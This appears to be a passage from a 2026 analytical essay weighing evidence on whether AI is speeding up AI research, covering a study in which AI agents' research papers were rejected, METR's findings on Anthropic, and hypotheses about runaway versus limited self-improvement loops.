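A test closer to self-improvement came in the summer of 2026. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data meets data unlike what it learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

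Both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments with hardly any technical help. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims without rethinking the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways.

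Two failures alone prove little. If agents could write an acceptable paper half the time, they would fail twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the 95% upper bound on their success rate is 78%. The low scores and detailed records are much more informative. The agents failed for similar reasons each time, and their scores were too low to suggest that they were just unlucky. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance either.

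Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance, so rejection was the expected result and should not have changed their views much. The engineering was the surprise, because nine of the eleven who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

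The study is good evidence that agents could not yet replace researchers on open-ended questions, but it had almost no power to detect a speed-up in research that people still direct. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a measurable score. The two rejections are therefore compatible with METR's finding that AI assistance has sped up Anthropic's research.

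### What outsiders could see in 2026

In the spring, Todd judged from public data that AI had made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Outside estimates put Claude Mythos Preview on the existing trend of the public index. Todd's reading was reasonable, but the public data were unlikely to show a large acceleration even if one had occurred.

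The public index rises by about 14 points a year, so a doubled pace would add slightly more than one extra point a month. Suppose the pace doubled in October 2025 and companies released models three months after their staff began using them. By April 2026, released models would reflect only three months of faster progress, or roughly 3.5 extra points. Mythos Preview alone was more than 3.5 points above the old trend on Anthropic's own index, so ordinary differences between models could easily hide the effect. If the public data had a 20% chance of revealing the change by then, someone who initially thought the change 20% likely should still have thought it 17% likely after finding no sign of it.

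The faster trend became much clearer when METR later included unreleased models. The earlier lack of evidence for it had proved less than it seemed to, because outsiders had little data on the unreleased models, where the change was happening.

Outsiders had heard from people inside the companies. thezvi argues that those with access to private information had been warning loudly for some time, and that METR's findings should have surprised nobody. Outsiders had reason to discount these warnings, because the companies benefit when investors think their technology is advancing quickly. But company statements can also be understated, as Anthropic's public risk report was in METR's view.

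METR's failure to find major bottlenecks at Anthropic is also an argument from absence, this one for faster progress. METR could observe far more than any outsider, but a bottleneck may become visible only when a company runs into it. The result should therefore lower the estimated chance of a bottleneck moderately, and by less for autumn 2027 than for the next few months.

A doubling in the pace of progress does not establish runaway self-improvement either, because a feedback loop that speeds up research and then levels off would also produce one. The table compares three hypotheses, using invented probabilities.

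| Hypothesis | Probability before METR's report | Chance it gave to a doubled pace by October 2026 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| A loop that speeds up research, then levels off | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| No significant loop | 40% | 5% | 7% |

With these numbers, the report doubles the probability of a runaway, but the limited loop remains more likely. The report is mainly evidence against the view that AI contributes little to its own development. Telling a runaway from a limited loop requires knowing whether the pace keeps rising as AI takes over more of the research, and a single comparison between two periods can't show that.
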